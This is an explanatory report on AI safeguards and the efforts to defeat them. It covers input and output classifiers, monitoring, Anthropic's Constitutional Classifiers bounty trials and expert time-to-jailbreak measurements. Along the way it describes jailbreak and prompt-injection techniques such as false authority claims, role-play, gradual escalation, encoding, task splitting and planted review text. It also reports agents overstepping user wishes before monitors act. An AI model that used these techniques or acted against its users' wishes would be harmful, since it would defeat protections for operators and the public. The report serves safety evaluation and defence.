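# How Deployed AI Systems Withstand Prolonged Attempts to Bypass Their Safeguards, and What Monitoring and Red-Teaming Each Contribute

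## How deployed AI systems are protected and how people try to get past the protection

A deployed AI system is a model that a company has made available to users through a chat page, an app, or a programming interface (API) that other businesses use to build products. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs that produce text and, when given tools, can also browse the web, run code and send messages. These abilities can also help a fraudster or someone preparing a cyberattack, so developers add safeguards, which include anything that stops or limits harmful use, from how they train the model to closing a user's account. Some people try to get past the safeguards out of curiosity, for prize money, or because they want what the safeguards block, and some keep trying for days.

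The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review by experts from many countries, groups the defences by when they apply. Training makes the model itself resist misuse, filters around the model operate while people use it, and monitoring tools help to detect misuse afterwards.

An online shop might run its customer assistant on a model rented from an AI company. The shop might put a staff discount code in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and tell the model never to reveal it. Something similar happened in 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. People talked it into giving out numerous discount codes over Slack, and it also gave away a tungsten cube. Stronger models later made the shop profitable, but human manipulation remained a problem, according to The Decoder's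 *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

### One request, from the account to the later review

If a visitor to the online shop asks for the code, the first barrier is the account. The AI company can verify the business that rents the model, cap the number of requests it may send in a given time (a rate limit) and withhold the most sensitive abilities. It usually knows much less about the visitor. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, advises businesses to check who their end users are. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI vendors document, OpenAI does not enforce this advice and leaves the check entirely to the business. The shop may well let anyone use the model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, calls these account controls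 access safeguards because they restrict who can get in. System safeguards apply to people who already have access.

The next step is input screening, in which a classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or harmful, reads the message before the main model does. According to documentation by the chipmaker Nvidia, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), such a check can reject the message, which ends all processing, or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. One of Nvidia's filters pairs a trained classifier with a plain keyword search. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. In the shop, a keyword rule against "discount code" would stop the blunt request, but it would also stop a customer who wants to know why her own code has expired. A harmless request that a safeguard flags or blocks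 is called a false positive.

A message that passes the screen reaches the model, whose training is a separate layer of protection. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and to put the operator's instructions above the user's, so the assistant should answer that it cannot share the code.

If the model complies anyway, output screening can still hold back the reply. The shop's version is easy to build because the software only has to look for one string of characters. It works however the visitor phrased the request, unless the visitor got the model to write the code in an altered form. Dangerous knowledge can't be found by searching for a single string, so it requires more elaborate checks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a family of models in July, describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations touching on biology, chemistry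 or cybersecurity. A slower model, trained to reason about the company's rules, then examines those conversations and blocks high-risk replies. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activations as it writes. When a probe fires, the output pauses until a second check clears it. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a model that knows less biology instead of refusing it.

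OpenAI tested its screening on a deliberately hard set of examples. In biology, checking the prompt caught 87.7% of cases, checking the reply caught 89.7%, and the two together caught 94.8%. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If the two cybersecurity checks had missed cases independently, together they would have caught about 95%. Instead they caught barely more than the reply check alone, so most cases missed by one were also missed by the other. Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail on different cases, which is why OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

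All these checks act before the visitor has the code. Real-time monitoring checks an exchange as it happens so that the company can block it. In offline monitoring, the company later reviews stored traffic to find misuse and act on accounts, partly with software that looks for patterns across many conversations. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company condenses individual interactions into summaries and searches those for behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. OpenAI may respond to misuse by watching the account more closely, moving it to stricter blocking, cutting its access to advanced biology or cyber abilities, or banning it. Banning the shop would affect all its customers, so OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic and can then act against the one visitor.

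How much a late response helps depends on the harm. A shop can cancel a leaked code within minutes, but no one can take back instructions for making a toxin once someone has read them. AI agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so even a monitor that runs alongside them can respond too late. OpenAI has a monitor that watches for agents overstepping their user's wishes and can pause them, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

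A company can make any of the filters stricter, but they will then block more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block out of caution a "safety margin", and made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured the trade-off on two OpenAI models with safeguards switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and 1% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later, refused 82.9% of the requests marked for refusal and 4.7% of the harmless ones.

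### Jailbreaks, and instructions planted by strangers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or operating a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single task, such as getting a shop's chatbot to reveal a particular code. A universal jailbreak unblocks most or all of a class of harmful requests without new work for each one. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the AI Security Institute, compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project takes. This is much more serious than getting a model to say something toxic once. Davies also found that jailbreaking the same model can take far longer for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, because companies concentrate their effort on a few domains. A system card can therefore accurately report strong safeguards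 in one domain while a screenshot accurately shows the same model failing in another.

OpenAI thinks any model built on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on explosives and other sensitive topics from Fable 5, and posted screenshots as evidence along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, which would require getting past its core safeguards and obtaining meaningful help. Anthropic does not try to keep its system prompts secret and publishes them. The shop's secret is in its system prompt, so an attacker there would only need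 to extract the prompt to succeed.

The person typing is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. For example, if the shop's assistant consults product reviews, an attacker could post a review containing a line that tells the assistant to forward the customer's personal discount code to an outside address. The assistant could then come across that line when an honest customer asks about shoes.

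The two attackers face different safeguards. An attacker who holds the account sees every reply and can adjust, but the failed attempts are all linked to that account, which the company can slow down or ban. An attacker who plants content has to wait for someone's agent to read it and may never see a reply, though they can test the content on their own account first. Bans and rate limits on the account being used don't stop this second attacker, because that account belongs to the victim, whose request is innocent. The remaining defenses are the agent's own resistance, screening of what the agent reads, and limits on what it may do without asking.

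People use these terms differently. OpenAI calls prompt injection "direct" when users try to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" when the overriding instructions are in third-party content. A report by NIST, the US standards agency, classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison calls this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

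### The main types of attack

In the simplest approach, the visitor falsely claims to have permission, writing as the shop's manager or as an auditor who needs the code for a check. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (Russinovich, 2024) described a version that worked on many leading models of the time, in which the user presented a forbidden request as safe, legitimate research. Microsoft reported that GPT-4 resisted it unless the claim was in the system message, which most products do not let users write.

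In role-play, the visitor asks for a story in which a character reads out the code. In gradual escalation, the visitor starts with harmless questions about how discounts work and moves a little closer to the code with every turn, until the forbidden step looks like a small one. In disguised wording, the visitor uses another language, an encoding or odd spelling to keep a filter from recognising the request.

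Users can split a harmful task by asking for parts that look innocent and assembling them elsewhere. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes simulated conversations in which an assistant completes one subtask after another until the subtasks' harmful purpose becomes clear. OpenAI also considers cases in which users spread the parts over several sessions, accounts and products, so no single conversation contains the pattern.

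In automated trial and error, a program writes variants of an attack, sends them and builds on whichever get furthest. The experiments in *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) include automated attacks on a model that must keep a word secret, with further checks on its input and output, which is essentially the same problem the shop faces.

### Why a hundred tries differ from one

The secret-word task comes from Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a password out of a model and each level has different defences. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports that more than a million players have submitted over 40 million prompts and guesses since May 2023. Its analysis groups all of one player's tries at a level into a session, which is the right unit for studying persistence because a player who fails can try again knowing a little more.

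Attackers get part of that knowledge from refusals. A reply in the assistant's own words suggests that the message reached the model. An instant stock message points to an input filter, and text that breaks off halfway points to a check on the output. Companies disclose some of this information deliberately because honest users need it. *Beyond Training* reports that Anthropic's API marks a classifier's refusal with a signal that software can read. The shop can use the signal to handle a blocked request gracefully, but an attacker's program could use it to sort its failed attempts. Adaptive attacks, which attackers adjust to the particular defence and its responses, depend on such hints.

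Official testers can see information that outside attackers cannot. For GPT-5.6, this included the monitoring model's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which OpenAI showed them in real time. An hour of their testing may therefore be worth many hours of an outsider's.

Repeated attempts help even an attacker who learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Some targets resist every variant of a trick, which lowers the chance of success, while attackers who learn from earlier attempts raise it.

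An attack success rate can count single attempts that worked or scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts worked, and it means little unless the reader knows which. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 prompt injections, collected in its public contests, against OpenAI's models. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, scored query by query, Astra withstood 99.79% of planted instructions. The two tests used different attacks, so the counting method does not explain the whole gap between Astra's results, but anyone who knew only the 99.79% figure would underestimate a patient attacker. A live attacker can also adapt, while Gray Swan's list of attacks was fixed.

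Rate limits and bans make repeated attempts from one account harder, but an attacker can open more accounts. An attacker can also practise on another system, which leaves nothing in the target company's logs. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, whose contests have drawn more than 15,000 people, has described jailbreaks that were found on small, freely downloadable models and transferred directly to the leading commercial systems.

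### What testing before release can settle

Developers try to find weaknesses before attackers do. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to break a system's safeguards, and bug bounties extend this by paying outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and had four private firms attack the system for more than a month. The best jailbreak from the automated search barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after further fixes.

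That zero is good evidence about one attack but tells us little about attacks that nobody had tried yet. The AI Security Institute had found other universal jailbreaks in the same system and expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

Testing before release can show that known attacks fail and give a rough idea of how much skilled work a new one takes. It cannot show how many people will try to attack the system or what they want. The results also describe the system only as it was when tested. The AI Security Institute names several developments that call for new tests, including new tools linked to the model, third-party agent software and newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Some attacks appear only in live traffic, such as when a user spreads one request over twenty accounts. Understanding a case of prolonged attack therefore requires knowing both what testing had established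 before release and what the company could learn or stop only once the system was in use.

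## Anthropic's misuse classifiers under public attack, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic repeatedly paid outsiders to attack Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It published many of the results. Anthropic worried less about a single leaked fact than about a person without expertise getting reliable answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. That person would need a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many questions, so the trials measured how hard it is to find one.

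### From written rules to a filter

The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), explains how to turn such rules into a working filter.

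The researchers start with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to answer without refusing. This model writes questions for every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. Another model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless requests from contractors, so that the classifiers learn not to flag them. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and use the same pipeline to generate a new training set.

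They use this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier labels the user's whole prompt. The output classifier runs while Claude is writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate crosses a threshold. To train it, the researchers give every partial version of a reply the label of the complete reply, and penalise the gap between label and estimate at each token. The user may already have read part of the reply before the system cuts it off. In one automated test, the system stopped too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

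Most of the protection comes from the classifiers and little from Claude's training. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attackers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model that had only its refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Even the helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse, gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because the attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that the meaning changed.

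### Two months in private, one week in public

For the first trial, a bounty run through the security company HackerOne, Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants. Those invited ranged from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters, and 183 became active. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for finding one technique that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. An automated grader passed an answer if it scored at least half as well as the helpful-only model's answer. The participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could learn which answers had passed and try once more.

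Sharma and colleagues estimated the total time participants spent from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the usual summary of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious, though participants may have overstated their hours.

None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions at the half-detail standard, and nine got answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, no report got past five questions, and the best attacker reached six by combining all their reports. Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by evading the classifiers. The attackers rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain the right keywords. One report looked like a universal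 jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response.

The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to impose on its customers. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded Claude and needed 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The participants in the first bounty never attacked this version, so the hours they spent are little evidence of how well it resists attack.

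Anthropic opened the second trial to everyone from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a user who complained that the community was doing the company's work "with no reward". On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

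Anthropic's classifiers held for the first five days of its week-long jailbreak challenge, in which 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants passed every level on the sixth and seventh days. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts them as four teams. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working together, used a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's technique was borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last one, parts of the answer typed in beforehand. Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

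Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company's case that its protections were strong enough for a more dangerous model, also describes how much effort the winners needed. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. After passing seven levels, they still needed at least three more hours to pass the eighth. On the sixth question, attackers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader, which a criminal would not have. The winning answers also tended to contain less than an unguarded model would give. On the sixth question, they scored 6.0 on average, compared with 9.6 for an unguarded model. Anthropic points out that people moved on as soon as they passed, so some could perhaps have extracted more.

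### One classifier that reads both sides

Further attacks exposed a weakness in the design itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who scattered a harmful question through harmless material and had Claude reassemble it, so that the input classifier did not detect it. Others got Claude to reply in code words or riddles, which seem harmless without the user's request, and the output classifier does not receive that request. These attacks often made Claude less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. Because the loss varies so much, the researchers expect attackers to find versions that reduce Claude's capability less.

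Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the reply together with the prompt that produced it. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones on instead of refusing them. Its false alarms therefore use extra computing time but do not annoy users.

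In the final version, a probe does the first check. It scores harmfulness with a learned weighted sum of Claude's internal activations, the numbers Claude already computes while processing text, so it takes almost no extra compute. Training on averages over 16 consecutive tokens keeps one odd word from triggering the probe. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The combination performs better than either part alone because their errors overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

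Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs against paid attackers. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single technique got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries | Computation (old pair = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
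| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a technique that got the system to answer all eight questions.

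Anthropic reports that extra computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and refusals of harmless requests from 0.38% to 0.05%. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the improvement. The 1% assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model than the one behind the 23.7%, so the same filter would add a smaller percentage. The 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. When the researchers rebuilt the old design and measured it on live traffic, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so on a like-for-like basis refusals fell by about a third. The saving in computation is still large, since the new system needs 3.5% of what the rebuilt old one did.

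### What "none found" means

If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance is 5% when r is about 3/T, which is the highest plausible rate after a trial with no successes (the 95% upper bound). For a 3,000-hour trial, this bound is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. A system with that rate isn't an easy target, but a hundred people who each spend ten hours a week on it could still find about one jailbreak a week.

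At the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound tightens to about one per 1,600 hours. For the successor's 1,736 hours, the bound is looser, at one per 580 hours. The newer system may well be stronger, but its clean record on universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence than the prototype's because people attacked it for less time.

The public demonstration produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If that were the true rate, a 3,000-hour trial would produce none 44% of the time. The two systems could therefore be equally strong, even though the first bounty produced none.

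Some hours of attack plainly test a safeguard more than others, although all of this assumes they are equal. The first bounty's 3,000 hours come to about 16 per active participant, and the fastest winner of the demonstration needed 33. Some people in the bounty must have worked much longer than average, but much of the total was probably people's first hours, when they had little chance of success. A thousand hours of attack is a much weaker test if a hundred people spend ten hours each than if twenty people spend fifty.

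Pay also affects how hard attackers try. In the first bounty, attackers qualified for payment once an answer was half as detailed as the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve it. By 2025 the top reward was $26,000, which Anthropic calculates as $520 an hour for a skilled attacker who needs 50 hours. That may attract more skilled attackers, but someone who wants a weapon or hopes to sell the jailbreak has other incentives.

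A footnote by Cunningham and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of how attackers' skill and tools affect the results. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated attack later beat the original Constitutional Classifiers as well. A bound based on hours of mostly manual work is therefore weak evidence of how well a system resists automated attacks that can run continuously.

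Attackers can also share what they find, but the formula treats each discovery as a separate event. Once somebody posts a working technique, the next person may need only minutes to get past the safeguards. The time to the first public jailbreak then matters more than the average time per attacker.

The successor had one high-risk weakness in 198,000 queries. At the old design's rate, that many queries would have turned up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the last row of the table alone does not prove that the successor is harder to break. The three designs that read both sides of the exchange had a combined 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. This is better evidence that reading both sides helps, although the researchers changed the questions and rewards between campaigns.

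### Failures too rare to show up in a test

A system that withstands universal jailbreaks can still occasionally give a harmful answer. Suppose one query in 100,000 of a given kind produces one. A test with 1,000 such queries has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If users send a million of them after release, about ten will produce harmful answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that is refused once may get an answer on the five-hundredth try. The researchers call the share of a query's answers that are harmful its elicitation probability, p. Recording only that a query was refused loses this information, because a query with a p of 1% and one with a p of one in a billion can both be refused on the first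 attempt.

Most of the risk comes from a few queries with unusually high p, and a larger batch will contain queries with even higher p. To estimate how high p will get, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the size of the deployment. From the predicted values they can calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one reply, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

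They tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a model to write up to 100,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases, and in 72% of cases over a wider range of settings. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from average behaviour.

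The forecasts covered scales up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Real deployments can be far larger than that, and nobody has checked whether the trend stays linear at that size. The method also assumes that users after release send the same mix of queries as the testers and don't adapt to the replies, but the winners of Anthropic's demonstration spent nearly all their effort adapting. For persistent attackers, such a forecast is probably closer to a minimum than to a best guess. It is more useful for the many people who try once or twice and leave.

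A single harmful answer matters less when an attacker needs many of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a weapons project of 50 steps that must all succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success per step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. With an unguarded model, the whole project then succeeds about 8% of the time. Their best attacker got full detail on six questions in ten, and they generously assume half detail on the rest, which averages 77% per step. Over 50 steps, this leaves a chance of about two in a million. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, and it probably overstates the protection, because people can notice a failed step, ask again and recover. Still, it explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The argument fails for any harm that needs only one or two good answers, and the company accepts that its protection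 is weaker there.

### Prototypes, artificial rules and the live system

These trials may not show how well Anthropic's deployed classifiers resist real attackers. The first bounty's prototype refused almost half of all traffic. The demonstration used classifiers that Anthropic never deployed, and the ones it did deploy were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. The questions were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker might ask only easy ones. Their difficulty varied widely. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question, and only four contained answers to the hardest.

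Anthropic concedes most of this in its safeguards report, saying there is no guarantee that the deployed system is as robust as the one people attacked. The company adds that attackers had little experience with classifiers at the time and would probably improve. But some of the demonstration's artificial rules helped the attackers. They learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration. The company argues that in normal service it could have investigated repeatedly flagged users and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

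Anthropic has also moved its testing closer to the released product. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of its classifiers (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). This version blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks replayed from the first bounty, compared with 93.1% for the old prototype. The replay shows only that the developers had fixed previously found weaknesses. Live attackers still found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports remedies for them. The company then switched the classifiers on for Claude Opus 4, at first only against biological weapons. It has since built cybersecurity classifiers too, including one for Fable 5 (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*,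 2026).

The rest of Anthropic's reply relies on work done after release. Offline monitoring can use slower and better classifiers to look for jailbreaks that got through, outside firms watch forums and black markets, and the company retrains its classifiers on what these efforts find. In one experiment, the researchers split about 16,000 attack prompts by date, had a model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could add days. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

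With all of this in place, Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. Its safety case allowed for this. To limit the damage, it relied on quick repairs and on the weeks a weapons project takes. The experiment supports the claim that repairs can be quick once the company has examples, but it does not show how long an unreported jailbreak would stay in use.

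Anthropic's standing bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, addresses the complaint about prototypes more directly. Participants attack the model and classifiers live on Anthropic's most advanced system for rewards of up to $35,000, and the programme also tests whether monitoring detects them. But participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish the questions or, without permission, any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Outsiders therefore cannot count the live system's failures as they could count the demonstration's four winners, though there are good reasons not to circulate questions about biological weapons.

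A bounty of this kind gives attackers a model with the filters switched on, so however long they work, they cannot find traffic that the classifiers never check. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an Anthropic risk report had disclosed such a gap, which lasted 11 months.

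## How long expert testers need: the UK AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute measures time to jailbreak, the working time its own experts need to find a jailbreak of a stated kind. Anthropic's bounties recorded how long a large and mixed group of outsiders needed to break a safeguard. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried. Whether experts can break a system therefore no longer distinguishes strong systems from weak ones, but the time they need still does. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, relies on this measure throughout his talk on jailbreaks, though he calls it "pretty rough".

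### What the testers see and what counts as success

The testers pose as attackers with the companies' agreement. The AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so the work depends on what each company is willing to share. OpenAI shared a great deal for tests of its biological safeguards: unreleased prototypes, its internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. The testers could also read the monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI switched off some mitigations and some enforcement so that they could attack parts of the system separately.

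All of this saves the testers time. They can use a model without guardrails to see what a full answer looks like, and read the monitor's reasoning to learn why an attempt failed. Where enforcement is off, they can fail hundreds of times without losing their account.

The testers work on one class of forbidden requests at a time, such as biological misuse or hacking. The Institute counts a universal jailbreak as strong if the information it extracts is nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. In its best-known comparison, between two models released six months apart, the Institute instead reports how often each model complied. It warns that compliance does not show whether an answer was correct or whether a novice could have used it.

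The measure counts only the time people spend, not the time their automated tools run. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers using a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts, until it produced instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. Such a program can run unattended. A jailbreak that took an expert a few hours may therefore have required a very large number of queries, which an outsider would have to send from accounts the company can monitor.

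### From minutes to hours

In April 2024, the Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested publicly available models with their safeguards in place. Its *Fourth progress report* announced the main findings in May. These were the Institute's first published results, and they gave little indication of how long attacks take because basic ones worked almost every time.

By December 2025 the Institute had reported a large difference in how long experts needed to bypass the safeguards of two leading systems, which it did not name. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability in the earlier model, which then complied with 98% of biological misuse requests. An expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for the model that followed six months later, and that attack achieved 89% compliance. The UK government called the change "a roughly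 40-fold improvement".

However, the ratio compares two different activities. It took ten minutes to look up an existing attack on the earlier model and seven hours to invent one for the later model. If nobody had published an attack on the earlier model, the expert might have needed much longer. Part of the improvement is that the known attacks had stopped working, which is useful because people without much skill will probably try those first.

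The Institute gives only one time for each model, so the difference between them could partly reflect luck. If testers make discoveries at a steady average rate, as assumed for Anthropic's bounties, and two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the later one takes at least r times as long as the earlier one is 1/(1 + r). Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, and 1/43 is about 2.3%, so the later model was very probably harder to break. The size of the difference is much less certain, with a 95% interval for the true ratio of about 1.1 to more than 1,600. Experts search more systematically than this calculation assumes, which should narrow the range, but one success per system is too little data to support a figure as exact as 40.

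### The 2026 rounds

OpenAI's system cards contain newer results, mostly about hacking. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the Institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not check whether the final fix worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had confirmed in their own campaigns.

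The safeguards held up better in biology. Sustained attacks by experts got GPT-5.5 itself to give forbidden answers, but the monitoring model identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the complete system blocked those that OpenAI had verified.

OpenAI tightened GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards until they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. The Institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. Blocking can increase tenfold with little change in the time experts need to find a jailbreak, because a stricter filter stops more people who ask plainly, but an expert needs only one kind of request that still gets through.

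OpenAI's September 2026 account of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra covers work by its own team, SecureBio and four private firms, but no round by the Institute. The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This may well be progress, since private firms testing GPT-5.6 had found problems for OpenAI to fix before launch, but the test also changed. GPT-5.6's testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI describes the access for Astra as feedback on which stages of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. An attack on Astra also had to leave the model able to do the work, which in cybersecurity meant building working exploits on a benchmark called ExploitBench.

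OpenAI's own red team had more information than the outside firms, because much of its work used Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. The outside firms' report of finding none was accurate, but OpenAI's team had found some in the same system.

### Large differences between systems

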